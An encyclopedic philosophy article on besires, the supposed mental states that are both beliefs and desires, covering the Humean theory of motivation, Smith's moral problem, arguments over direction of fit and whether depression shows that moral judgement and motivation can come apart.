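# Besires: whether one mental state can be both a belief and a desire

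## Belief, desire and the idea of a besire

A besire is a supposed single mental state that is both belief-like and desire-like, in that it represents how things are and moves the person who has it to act. The idea comes from the theory of moral judgement. Someone who thinks "I ought to help her" seems both to hold an opinion, which could be correct or mistaken, and to feel some pull towards helping. Philosophers usually assign these two roles to separate states, a belief and a desire, whereas a besire would fill both.

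J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire", from "belief" and "desire", in "The Legacy of Emotivism", a 1986 essay in a collection on A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*. Emotivism is Ayer's view that moral statements express feelings and state no facts. Much of the later literature on besires is by people who think there are none. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, points out that Michael Smith and Simon Blackburn, two leading writers on moral motivation, both introduce the concept to argue against it and so strengthen their own theories.

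### Belief, desire and credence

Beliefs and desires are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a "that"-clause expresses, and it can be true or false. When Galileo believed that the earth moves, for example, his belief was directed at the proposition that the earth moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a belief as true if and only if the world is the way its owner believes it to be, and a desire as satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way its owner wants. The entry compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands.

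Suppose Ana believes the nine o'clock train is running, and it isn't. Her belief is mistaken and she ought to drop it. If she only wants the train to be running, her desire is not mistaken, and she would like the timetable to change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs should match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match desires. Elizabeth Anscombe drew the contrast in *Intention* (1957), and Smith later recast it in terms of how each state tends to respond when the person who has it perceives that things are otherwise.

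"Desire" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, philosophers often use the word for any motivational state. In that sense, a person who goes to the dentist reluctantly still desires to go. Some writers prefer the term "pro-attitude" for the broad sense, to distinguish it from appetite and longing.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Desires vary in strength too, but strength of desire is a different quantity. A farmer and a bride can both think rain tomorrow is a little more likely than not, with a credence of 0.6, even though the farmer wants rain and the bride doesn't.

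### The Humean theory of motivation

A man gets up from the sofa and walks to the refrigerator. When his wife asks why, he says that he is thirsty and that there is water in there. His answer gives a desire (to quench his thirst) and a belief (that opening the refrigerator is a way to do it). Without the thirst, he could know where the water is and still stay on the sofa. If he were thirsty but lacked the belief, he would have no reason to go to the refrigerator rather than the tap.

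The Humean theory of motivation generalises from cases like this one. It is named after David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason is "the slave of the passions". Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that an action is explained by two distinct states, an intrinsic desire and a means-end belief. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and a means-end belief is a belief that some action would bring that thing about. On this theory, action always needs a desire as well as a belief, and the two are, in Hume's phrase, distinct existences, so a person could have either without the other. Law writes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that I may believe anything at all, but I will not act without a separate desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of a person who judges that an antibiotic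 is the most effective cure for an infection. She can judge this without feeling moved one way or the other. She takes the pill if she also believes that she has the infection and either wants to get better or judges that she ought to treat it.

According to Smith, the strength of a rational person's desire for the means is proportional to the strength of their desire for the end and to their credence, or degree of confidence, in the belief that connects them. The simplest version multiplies the two. If the man's desire for a drink is 10 on some arbitrary scale and his credence that the refrigerator holds water is 0.9, his desire to open it is 9. If his credence is 0.2, that desire is 2. If he has just drunk a glass of water and no longer wants a drink, his desire to open the refrigerator is zero, even though his credence is unchanged.

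That last case is central to the intuitive appeal of the Humean position. Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, develops it with the same refrigerator example. You are thirsty and on your way to open the door when you notice a bottle on the table and drink from that instead. You no longer want to open the refrigerator, but you still believe there is water in it because you remember putting it there. The belief and the desire can even vary in opposite directions, since the strength of the desire depends on how much water is in the body and the strength of the belief depends on what the person saw. A very thirsty person with poor eyesight may doubt that the thing on the shelf is water and still be desperate to reach it, while someone with good eyesight and no thirst is sure that it is water and indifferent to it.

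Nobody thinks that a belief about what is in a refrigerator is a besire. Defenders of besires can accept the Humean account of such beliefs, and of beliefs about antibiotics, and still hold that some other beliefs are besires.

### Three claims that do not fit together

Moral judgements are the obvious candidates for such beliefs. We argue about them as if there were something to get right, look back on some of our old opinions as errors, and talk of moral progress. Brokensha (2019), in *Beliefs, Desires, & Hybrids*, counts these habits as the main intuitive support for treating moral judgements as beliefs. But a change of moral judgement also reliably brings a change in motivation. If a friend becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong and then orders steak without any reluctance, we wonder whether she was really convinced.

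Put those two observations next to the Humean theory and there is a problem. It consists of three claims:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs (cognitivism).
2. Moral judgements motivate by themselves (a strong form of motivational internalism).
3. Beliefs alone never motivate (the Humean theory).

If moral judgements are beliefs and motivate by themselves, then some beliefs motivate by themselves, which contradicts the Humean theory that no belief does. Smith made a version of this puzzle famous in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Thirty years later, Smith still regards it as the central organising problem of metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

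Non-cognitivists reject cognitivism. They hold that a moral judgement is a desire, a feeling of approval or some other motivational state, so its power to move people needs no further explanation. The view is usually traced to Hume, who wrote that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you will not find the vice in it until you look into yourself and find a sentiment of disapproval. The difficulty is that desires and feelings do not seem to be true or false. Brokensha quotes an example from Andrew Fisher, in which a bus hits a cyclist and she shouts at the driver. Her anger could be faked or sincere, but nobody would call it true or false, because it does not describe anything. Non-cognitivists therefore need to explain what people are doing when they call a moral opinion mistaken.

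Externalists reject internalism and say that a moral judgement is an ordinary belief, which moves people only when they have some separate desire, such as the desire to do what is right. Most people have such a desire most of the time, which would explain why moral judgement and motivation usually occur together. Externalists can readily accept that a person might know what she ought to do and not care. Internalists doubt that such a person could exist, or think that something would have to be wrong with her.

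Anti-Humeans reject the Humean theory in different ways. According to the PhilPapers survey, some rationalists agree that every intentional action needs a prior desire, but hold that a belief can produce that desire without help from an earlier one. On this view, believing that you have a moral obligation to give $200 to Oxfam would directly cause you to want to give it, but the belief and the desire would remain two states. Besire theorists say instead that the moral belief is already a motivational state, so it doesn't need to produce a separate desire. A besire theorist can even accept that every action needs a desire, because on her view the besire is one, but she has to reject the Humean claim that belief-like and desire-like states are always distinct.

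Smith gives up none of the three outright, but he softens internalism. On his view, a person who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is to that extent irrational. The desire can then be a separate state that rationality requires her to have. Edwards also lists Christine Korsgaard as combining cognitivism with internalism without positing besires. Bromwich notes a general worry about softened views of this kind. If belief and motivation are linked only "other things being equal", the motivation depends partly on factors outside the belief, and it is no longer clear in what sense it is internal to the belief.

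Anti-Humean views are older than the word "besire". Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can be enough to move someone, and that the desire we then attribute to her follows from her being moved and need not be an independent source of motivation. John McDowell, in papers of 1978 and 1979, argued that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can by itself account for what she does, so that someone who is unmoved does not see the situation in quite the same way. McDowell's view is the closest to the idea of a besire, since it makes motivation part of how the person sees the situation. Mark Platts is harder to classify. His *Ways of Meaning* (1979) contains one of the most quoted statements of the direction-of-fit contrast, and philosophers often group him with McDowell as treating belief and desire in moral judgement as one state. Edwards,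 however, cites him for a non-cognitive account of how moral judgements represent things.

### What form a besire could take

The claim that one state is both a belief and a desire does not specify what it is a belief about or what it is a desire for. Some versions of the idea fail on this question, even without considering the evidence.

In the simplest version, a besire that p is a single state that is both a belief that p and a desire that p. If the judgement "I ought to save the drowning child" is such a state, it represents the person as having an obligation and is also a desire that she have that obligation. If her belief is true, she already has the obligation, so her desire is satisfied while the child is still in the water. If her belief is false, the desire would move her to bring an obligation into existence, which she could do by pushing a child into the pond. Neither desire has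 anything to do with moral motivation. Park and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare both make the basic objection, that a besire of this sort would be a wish to create a moral fact. According to the notes, the belief that racism is wrong brings a desire that there be less racism, not a desire to change whether racism is wrong.

Using the other proposition, "I save the child", as the single content does not help. A person standing at the edge of the pond could sensibly want this, but if she believed that she was already saving the child, she would be deluded, and she would not have made a moral judgement.

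A besire worth discussing needs two contents, because it is both a belief that p and a motivation to do q. For example, a person believes she is obliged to save a child and is moved to save the child. Park finds this version in Margaret Little, who describes "a believing-attitude directed toward one proposition" together with a desiring attitude directed toward another, and in Sergio Tenenbaum, who assigns the two directions of fit to two contents, p and q. In Park's own, broader version, the desire is to act as if the belief were true, which would include praising a stranger who rescues the child and condemning a strong swimmer who stands and watches. This seems closer to how moral judgements work in practice, but it makes q much less definite, and a long list of dispositions looks less like the content of one state than "save the child" does.

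The two-content version specifies what the state is about, but not how its belief and desire roles are related. The state could be a single attitude with no parts that both represents and motivates, or a composite whose belief and desire parts can be distinguished in analysis. Edwards allows that a composite might still be a unitary state if the connection between its parts is substantial enough, for example if the belief and the desire are joined under conditions of full information, complete rationality or virtuous character. He compares this to a football team, which is one thing even though a coach can criticise the offence and the defence separately.

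A third possibility is that the belief and the desire are two distinct states that necessarily go together, so that nobody could judge that she ought to save the child without also wanting to save it. This pair resembles a besire from the outside, but a besire is a single state. David Brink's formulation of the moral problem, which Edwards uses as his framework, leaves room for this view. Brink splits the Humean theory into two claims: motivation involves a desire or pro-attitude, and no belief is necessarily connected with any desire or pro-attitude. A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the second.

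Weaker pairings of belief and desire are easy to find and are compatible with Hume's view. Brokensha discusses hybrid expressivism, the view that a moral judgement expresses both a belief and a separate non-cognitive state. On that view, a person who loses the desire no longer counts as making a moral judgement, but she could keep the belief.

### The separability test

A besire differs from these pairings of a belief and a desire only if neither its belief-like part nor its desire-like part can change or disappear while the other stays as it was. Smith's statement of the dispute, which Brokensha quotes, concerns the same condition. Humeans say that a person could always be in the belief-like state without being in the desire-like one, and anti-Humeans about moral judgement have to say that this is impossible. The standard is demanding, because two roles that occurred together in every human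 being who has ever lived would still fail it if they could occur separately in someone.

Uriah Kriegel's example of disappointment, also in Brokensha, shows why the standard has to be so high. Being disappointed that it is raining involves believing that it is raining and wanting it not to be. A person can stop minding the rain and still believe that it is raining, or see that the rain has stopped and still want a dry day. Disappointment is therefore a combination of two attitudes, even though English has one word for it and it may well feel like one thing. Nick Zangwill, a critic of besires, makes the same point when he says, in a passage that Edwards quotes, that besires are not supposed to be "gerrymandered mereological sums", meaning arbitrary bundles of a belief and a desire that could each occur alone.

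The test is better at ruling candidates out than at confirming them. Showing that a state's belief and desire roles can be separated is enough to show that it is not a besire. Failing to separate them is weaker evidence that it is one, partly because nobody may have tried the right circumstances, and partly because two distinct things can be necessarily connected. For example, every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, yet counting sides is not the same as counting angles. Someone who showed that moral belief and moral motivation could never be separated would have refuted the Humean claim of distinct existences, but would need a further argument to show that they are one state rather than two inseparable ones.

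Edwards defines a besire more loosely, by what it can explain. It is a unitary state that can account for both the objectivity of moral judgements and their power to motivate. This definition allows four kinds of besire. A besire might be both a belief and a desire, a special belief that can motivate without a desire, or a special desire that can represent how things are. It might also be neither a belief nor a desire. His example of this last kind is Linda Zagzebski's account of pity, on which the judgement "She is pitiful" can be true or false and also expresses an emotion that moves the person who has it. The four kinds lead to different answers to disputed questions in metaethics.

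| Kind of besire, according to Edwards | Is the moral judgement a belief? | Does motivation need a desire? | Must the judgement motivate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both belief and desire | Depends on the version | Yes | Yes |
| Special belief | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Special desire | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Edwards argues from this that a besire theory need not entail cognitivism or internalism. A theorist who thinks besires are special desires can deny that moral judgements are beliefs, while one who thinks they are special beliefs can say that they can motivate but do not always do so, which is a form of externalism. He also makes the fair practical point that an argument against one kind of besire may not affect the others, and that critics who claim there are no besires of any sort have often attacked only one kind.

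The claim about internalism fails the separability test, however. Suppose that a special belief motivates someone on Tuesday, and that on Wednesday the person holds the same belief with the same confidence but has no motivation. The belief-like part has then remained without the desire-like part. Edwards can still call the state a besire because it has the capacity to play both roles, but by that standard it is hard to see how it differs from an ordinary belief that is sometimes accompanied by a desire. If the two roles of a moral besire really cannot be separated, anyone who makes the moral judgement has some motivation to act on it, which is what internalism about those judgements claims.

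The claim about cognitivism holds up better, though it depends partly on terminology. The special desire in Edwards's scheme can be true or false, and many philosophers would call any such state cognitive, even if it isn't called a belief. A more direct reason why besires would not establish cognitivism or internalism is that both are theories of moral judgement, and a besire might be some other kind of state. *A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope is a besire. If so, the Humean division of the mind into beliefs and desires is incomplete, but it is still an open question whether the thought that I ought to save the drowning child is a belief, a desire or something else.

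## Direction of fit and the argument that besires are incoherent

Michael Smith holds that no mental state could have both directions of fit, and in *The Moral Problem* he calls the idea "just plain incoherent". His argument would rule out hope, moral judgement and any other proposed besire. Whether it succeeds depends on what a direction of fit is. Philosophers agree on the rough contrast between beliefs and desires, but they have tried to state it exactly in several ways, some of which leave more room for besires than others.

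### From a shopping list to a definition

Discussions of direction of fit usually begin with a story in Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists contain the same items. But suppose the man has "butter" on his list and buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should change it to "margarine".

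J. L. Austin used the phrase "direction of fit" in 1953, but in another sense. Anscombe did not use it, and Laitinen (2014), in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, credits its later development to John Searle and Mark Platts. Platts applied the contrast to beliefs and desires. On his formulation, falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and a false belief should be discarded. A desire has no failing merely because it is unsatisfied. Instead the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". This is crude because the world should not be changed to satisfy, for example, a desire to poison a neighbour. Sobel and Copp point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) that Platts did not endorse the formula himself.

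Smith wanted a version without the word "should". He planned to explain what normative judgements are with the help of beliefs and desires, and, as Law notes, the explanation would have gone in a circle if the notion of desire had already been normative. So Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, described how the two states behave. His definition in *The Moral Problem* concerns what happens to a state when its owner has "a perception with the content that not p", that is, when things look to her as if p were false:

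- If the state is a belief that p, it tends to disappear.
- If it is a desire that p, it tends to endure, and it disposes its owner to bring p about.

Smith offers this as a rough statement of part of what beliefs and desires do. Suppose Ben believes the window is shut, then sees that it is wide open. He stops believing it is shut. If he also wanted it shut, he still does, and he gets up to close it.

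### The argument step by step

With the definition in place, the argument against besires is short.

1. A belief that p tends to go out of existence when its owner has a perception that not-p.
2. A desire that p tends to endure when its owner has that perception, and disposes her to bring p about.
3. No state can tend both to go out of existence and to endure in the same circumstances.
4. So no state is both a belief that p and a desire that p.
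5. A besire would be both a belief and a desire.
6. So there are no besires.

The third premise is true by logic alone if "tends" means "usually does", because a state can't usually disappear and usually survive under the same conditions. But Law argues that Smith can't mean this. A definition of belief has to hold for every belief, and if some beliefs lacked the tendency, something else would have to make them beliefs. The better reading is that each belief has a disposition to disappear, even if something prevents it on a given occasion. Sugar is soluble in the same sense, although it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated.

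On that reading the premise is less secure, because dispositions can oppose each other. Someone who has had wine and coffee at lunch has some tendency to fall asleep in the afternoon meeting and some tendency to stay awake. A mental state with two opposed tendencies would be peculiar, but showing that it is impossible would take more argument. The definition also ignores some differences in circumstances. *A State of Besire* revises it so that one state can fade when the evidence against p is conclusive and persist when it is not.

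The premise also fails to exclude something close to what a besire theorist needs. Smith describes a desire as a state that endures and that disposes its owner to act. Only the endurance conflicts with his description of a belief. Kim Frost, who criticises the whole notion of direction of fit, points out that Smith has given no reason why a state could not both tend to disappear on a perception that not-p and dispose its owner to act. A besire theorist about moral judgement wants a similar state, one that gives way to evidence and moves people while they have it.

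This gap does not help much if both roles concern the same p. If a state disposed Ben to shut the window but tended to disappear when he saw that the window was open, he would usually lose it just when he could use it. While he had it, he would be disposed to shut a window he believed was already shut. Such a state would be useless, even if it is not contradictory.

### Two contents

The fourth step does not rule out a two-content besire, a single state that is both a belief that p and a desire that q. For the person at the pond, this state combines a belief that she ought to save the child with a desire to save the child. According to Laitinen, Huw Price made this reply to Smith in 1989, and Margaret Little and Sergio Tenenbaum have since defended versions of it.

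Suppose she sees that the child is still in the water. She perceives that she has not yet saved the child, and a desire to save the child should persist in the face of that perception and move her to act. The besire can do this, because nothing she has seen is evidence against her belief that she ought to save the child. Now suppose she learns that the "child" is a trained diver taking part in a rescue exercise. This is evidence against her belief that she has an obligation, so the besire tends to disappear, as a belief should. In neither case should the besire both persist and disappear in response to the same information.

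The conflict does not return in the exercise, even though she perceives both that she has no obligation and that the diver is still in the water. A desire has to persist when someone learns that it is so far unsatisfied, but it doesn't have to persist whatever else they learn at the same time. A man who wants to take an umbrella because he expects rain will usually stop wanting to when the forecast changes, even though he sees that he hasn't taken one. This doesn't show that he never had the desire.

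Laitinen reports a widespread consensus that no state has both directions of fit towards one content, but that a state might have different directions of fit towards different contents. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the view that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. He agrees that it would be "deeply problematic" for a state to have both directions of fit towards the same proposition, but on his view the state represents one proposition as true (that there is a reason to act) and another as something to be made true (that one acts). Gregory treats the directions of fit as two jobs that a state can do, and compares "belief" and "desire" to two names for one multi-purpose penknife, each of which draws attention to a different use.

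The two-contents reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that any besires exist. Smith also argues from cases such as depression, in which a person seems to keep a moral judgement but lose the motivation. That argument is about whether the judgement and the motivation can be separated, and it needs evidence about people. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments would not settle the dispute in the Humeans' favour, and he seems to have been right about the argument from direction of fit.

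Searle is unusual in thinking that a single content can have both directions of fit. His examples come from the theory of institutions. When a chairman declares a meeting closed, he represents it as closed and thereby closes it. In Raimo Tuomela's example, a group collectively accepts that squirrel pelt is money. The members take this to be true, and it is true because they accept it.

Laitinen argues that this can't be the right description. Suppose that a list has bananas on it and the basket contains none. If the list is to fit the basket, someone should delete the bananas from the list. If the basket is to fit the list, someone should put bananas in it. If someone does both, the basket has bananas in it but the list no longer includes them. Correcting both again restores the original mismatch, and so on without end. Searle could avoid the regress by saying that only one of the two has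 to change and it doesn't matter which. But then the representation would have no direction of fit, since the point of a direction of fit is to settle which one should change.

Laitinen adds that creating a fact is different from having a double direction of fit, and ordinary cases support this. If enough depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Their belief helped make itself true, yet none of them need have wanted the bank to fail. So a state can bring about what it represents without being a desire.

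### Beliefs that survive and desires that fade

The first two premises come from Smith's definition, and there are counterexamples to both. Sobel and Copp describe an experienced driver on a hot day who sees what looks like a puddle on the road. The driver has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but still believes that the road is dry. Law's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He imagines drawing the lines with a metre-stick, checking that they are equal, and then adding the arrowheads. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes they are equal.

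Smith could reply that the belief has a disposition to disappear but something is blocking it, as with the sugar in saturated water. This is plausible for some beliefs. Sobel and Copp's Fred is sure that it won't rain, sees enormous black clouds, admits that it looks like rain, and is still sure. We could say that what Fred sees disposes him to give up his belief, but his stubbornness prevents it. But the driver recognises the puddle as a trick of the light, so she has no inclination to change her mind. The same is true of Jim, who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would not let any appearance shake him, yet it would be absurd to conclude that he merely desires this rather than believing it.

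Some desires also do not endure. Law takes a case from Amartya Sen, who reported that women in India typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although by outside measures the women were no healthier. Sen suggests that the women had adjusted to knowing that health care was less available to them. Law concludes that they stopped wanting good care because they saw that they would not get it. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because the women were rating their health, and a person who has learned to expect little can call her health good and still want a doctor. But Smith's definition is in trouble if it is even possible for desires to adjust in this way, as those that philosophers call adaptive preferences do.

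Sobel and Copp's own example is Sue, a fair-weather fan. She supports the San Francisco 49ers only while they are doing well, and when she sees them losing, she loses her desire that they win. A defender of Smith might say that Sue really wants to be on the winning side. Sobel and Copp answer that she can only get this by supporting some team, and while she supports the 49ers she wants them to win. Smith had also suggested that a desire that p shows itself in a willingness to buy tickets for a lottery whose prize is that p comes about. This doesn't fit Sue either, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents, and a win awarded as a lottery prize would not be what she wanted.

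### What is a perception that not-p?

Smith might try to repair his definition by requiring that the driver take the appearance of a puddle to be accurate, since the driver would then surely stop believing that the road is dry. Sobel and Copp argue that this would be circular, because taking an appearance to be accurate is itself a belief, and Smith would be explaining belief in terms of belief. If he appeals to a mere appearance instead, the driver can dismiss it, and the definition gives the wrong result.

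They consider two replies on Smith's behalf. The first is that the perception must count as evidence against p. But it will affect the believer only if she regards it as evidence, which is again to have a belief. The second allows the incoming state to be of any kind, as long as its content is not-p. But the definition then misclassifies some states. A new desire not to visit Paris will tend to drive out an intention to visit Paris, although the intention was never a belief. And a settled contentment with never having seen Paris will tend to drive out the desire to see it. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) restates the circularity charge that the state Smith calls a perception looks and works like a belief.

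How much this matters for besires depends on what the definition is for. Sobel and Copp read Smith as trying to say what belief and desire are, and a circular definition cannot do that. Lloyd Humberstone thought that Smith was not offering such an analysis. If so, Smith can replace the perception with the belief that not-p. A belief that p can hardly survive in someone who clearly and consciously believes that not-p, while a desire that p easily can. The driver is then no longer a counterexample, because she does not believe that the road is wet. Sue still is, but there is a strong case despite her that no single state could respond to the belief that not-p in both ways. So the objections damage Smith's definition more than they help anyone defending a besire with one content. The two-contents reply remains the better defence for that person.

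### Definitions in terms of intentions and norms

Humberstone (1992) proposed that the difference lies in a person's background intentions about her own beliefs and wants. If B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the stroke for "given that", the two intentions are:

- for belief: Intend(not-Bp / not-p)
- for desire: Intend(p / Wp)

In words, a believer intends not to believe p given that p is false, and someone who wants p intends that p come about given that she wants it. The stroke cannot mean an ordinary "if", because "if p is false, I don't believe it" is logically equivalent to "if I believe it, p is true", which would give the formula for belief the same form as the one for desire. The conditional intention distinguishes them because it takes one side as fixed and concerns what to do about the other.

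This definition does not make besires impossible. Suppose someone has a state with the content p and has both intentions towards it. When p is false, she intends both to give up the state and to make p true. She can't do both without the kind of trouble that Laitinen describes, but doing either makes the other unnecessary. She therefore has the practical problem of choosing between them, which gives her a reason to avoid having such a state but doesn't prove that she couldn't have it. If the two intentions concern different contents, she doesn't have this problem.

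The definition has its own difficulties. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't lacks the intention to smoke given that he craves one. Humberstone recognised that "intend" is too strong for such cases, but he had no better word. Frost adds that an intention is a desire-like state, so the definition explains belief using something that already has the direction of fit it was meant to explain. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, raises a problem for Humberstone similar to the standard one for Smith, and turns to a normative account.

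Normative accounts bring the "should" back into direction of fit. *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar, 2025) quotes Gregory's version, in which a state is a desire that p if it gives its owner a subjective reason to make p true when p is false. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the owner's own point of view. The smoker's craving can give him such a reason even if he doesn't intend to act on it. Tenenbaum's account distinguishes two sorts of reasoning. When we reason about what is the case, the evidence ought to guide us, and a belief is defective if it doesn't respond properly to evidence. When we reason about what to do, a view of what is good ought to guide us, and a desire is defective if it doesn't direct us towards the good.

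Both accounts leave room for besires with two contents. A judgement that I ought to repay a debt could be defective because I have no debt, and could also give me a reason to pay. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* (2006) similarly proposes that a moral belief has a desire-like role in practical reasoning and belief-like satisfaction conditions. These accounts don't guarantee that such states exist, but a Humean who adopts one of them has to give up the quick argument against besires.

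Law thinks a normative account allows even a besire with a single content. He imagines someone offering you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you manage it, you have an epistemic reason to drop the belief, since there is no evidence for it, and a prudential reason to keep it. These reasons involve different kinds of "ought", so both can apply to one state without contradiction. Law infers that one state can have both directions of fit.

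Law's example shows only that a belief can be subject to conflicting norms. The money gives you a reason to keep the belief, but no reason to make it true. You would not try to bring pixies to the wall, and nobody would say that you want them there. To be desire-like as well, the belief would have to move you to bring about what it represents. The awkwardness in the case of Ben's window would then return, because you would be trying to bring about what you already believed to be so.

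Sobel and Copp raise two objections to normative accounts in general. Some accounts say that we ought to hold a belief that p only if p, while a desire that p can be proper even if p is false. These rely on the difference between being true and being satisfied, which direction of fit was supposed to explain. Other accounts concern how a state ought to relate to other mental states, and these face the mirage problem again. Sobel and Copp discuss Nick Zangwill's suggestion that a belief that p is a state that the perceptual experience that p would make rational. But the driver who sees the mirage has an experience of a puddle that does not make it rational for her to believe that there is one.

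They also object that these accounts have the explanation backwards. We criticise a belief for ignoring the evidence because it is a belief, just as murder is wrong because of what distinguishes it from other killings. If this is right, we learn less about whether besires are possible from a list of the norms that apply to a state than from an account of why those norms apply.

### Whether one notion can do all the work

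Smith uses direction of fit both to exclude besires and to argue directly that action always needs a desire. He argues that to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and that to be in such a state is to desire something. Mary Coleman objects that no single conception of direction of fit works at every stage of Smith's defence of the Humean theory.

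The argument faces a difficulty on either reading of "must". If "must" is normative, having a goal is being in a state that places a demand on the world. *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) raises the question of why a belief could not be such a state. If I believe that I must achieve some goal, my belief seems to place a demand on the world, so the last step, from goal to desire, no longer follows. If "must" instead describes a disposition to bring something about, the last step does follow, but a besire has that disposition too and so counts as a desire. The argument would then show that action needs a desire, but not that the desire is distinct from every belief. To exclude besires, Smith has to add that desires endure in the presence of a perception that not-p, a claim that plays no part in the argument about goals.

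In "On the Very Idea of a Direction of Fit" (2014), Frost proposes abandoning the notion of direction of fit. The phrase suggests a single relation between mind and world that can run either way. Frost looks for a norm that could be this relation and does not find one. It can't be a moral norm, because some desires ought not to come true. It can't be a matter of what is good for people, because a false belief may be good for someone and still be mistaken. It is also unclear whether a bare standard of correctness would work. If a bride wants sunshine and it rains, her desire is unsatisfied, but nobody would call the weather incorrect.

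Frost also thinks that most writers have misread the shopping story. Anscombe located one mistake in the detective's record and the other in what the shopper did. On Frost's reading, she was comparing a kind of mental state with a kind of event, and the idea of two mental states with opposite directions of fit was added later. Laitinen, replying to a similar reading by Richard Moran and Martin Stone, points out that both cases involve the same two things, the items listed and the items bought, with the priority reversed. That seems correct about shopping lists, but a shopping list expresses an intention or an order, and someone has made a mistake if it isn't carried out properly. The story is a poor guide to desires because a mere desire, like the bride's, may go unsatisfied without anyone having made a mistake.

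Others have reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) argues that the direction-of-fit metaphor is misleading because it ignores how complicated the roles of belief and desire are. Sobel and Copp allow that the metaphor may convey an intuitive sense of the difference between belief and desire, but they expect any successful account to mention many roles, including those that beliefs and desires play in inference.

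If they are right, Smith's argument loses its main premises, and a besire theorist also loses the simplest way of saying what a besire is. The theorist can still describe a besire by its roles. For example, I judge that I ought to repay a debt. I would drop that judgement if I found a receipt showing that I had already paid, I use it as a premise when I work out what I can afford, and it motivates me to go to the bank. None of these roles excludes the others. But if belief and desire each consist of many roles, a state could play most of the roles of belief and only a few of the roles of desire, and there may be no exact point at which it becomes both.

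## Whether moral belief and motivation come apart

The idea of a besire with two contents is coherent, so whether moral judgements are besires depends on the psychology of the people who make them. If someone can still judge that she ought to save a child after losing all motivation to do so, her judgement is not a besire.

A gap between moral belief and motivation counts against besires only if the motivation is entirely absent. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, distinguishes strong internalism, on which a person who judges that she ought to do something has overriding motivation to do it, from weak internalism, on which she has at least some. Besire theorists need only weak internalism, which allows for someone who thinks he ought to get up, feels some pull to do so and stays in bed.

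Suikkanen points out that anyone who thinks motivation is part of a moral judgement has to accept unconditional internalism, the view that the judgement always comes with motivation. They can't allow exceptions, as conditional internalists such as Smith do, for people who are, for example, psychologically abnormal or practically irrational. Making an exception for depressed people would mean admitting that the judgement can exist without the motivation.

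### Depression and listlessness

Michael Stocker argued in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that tiredness, illness or despair can leave people less and less motivated to seek what they still believe to be good. Smith used such cases against besires in *The Moral Problem*. Suppose Nora believes that she ought to visit her father in hospital, and normally goes twice a week. During a depression she stops. She still says that she ought to go, she knows that he is lonely, and if her brother were in the same position she would tell him to go. The argument runs as follows:

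1. Before the depression, Nora judges that she ought to visit her father and is motivated to visit him.
2. During the depression, she makes the same judgement with the same confidence.
3. During the depression, she has no motivation to visit him.
4. A besire cannot lose its desire-like part and keep its belief-like part.
5. So Nora's judgement was not a besire.

The third premise is harder to establish than it looks, because Nora's staying at home shows only that she isn't motivated enough to go. Depressed people often feel guilty about what they leave undone, and if Nora feels guilty, she probably still has some concern for her father. Perhaps she would visit him if it took no effort. Philosophers can stipulate that she has no motivation at all, but a besire theorist will then ask why we should think such a person is possible.

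McDowell, Little and Tenenbaum would question the second premise instead, and say that Nora no longer sees the situation as a virtuous person does. Tenenbaum, in a passage that Park quotes, says that anyone who holds this kind of view must treat a failure of motivation either as a failure to fully grasp the content of the moral belief or as a sign that the person has a different kind of moral belief. On this view, Nora can still report that her father is lonely, but his loneliness no longer strikes her as it did.

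Park objects that listless people sincerely say they have moral beliefs and know their own minds better than Tenenbaum does. If the state they report isn't a moral belief, it is hard to say what it is. Park adds that the belief that snow is white is still a belief even though it doesn't motivate anyone, so a lack of motivation is no reason to deny that someone has a moral belief. This second objection assumes that moral beliefs are like beliefs about snow, which besire theorists deny. The first is harder to answer, although people can be wrong about how well they understand something, as a student may be when he sincerely thinks he understands a theorem.

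The student's mistake shows when he tries to use the theorem. Likewise, if Nora's grasp is poorer than it was, she should also do worse at something other than visiting. She might fail to notice that a cancelled visit would hurt her father more on his birthday, misjudge which of two neglected relatives has the stronger claim on her, or let someone talk her out of her view with a bad argument. A psychologist could test these things without asking whether she is motivated. Depression also affects concentration, so the psychologist would have to compare her answers with those she gives to non-moral questions of similar difficulty.

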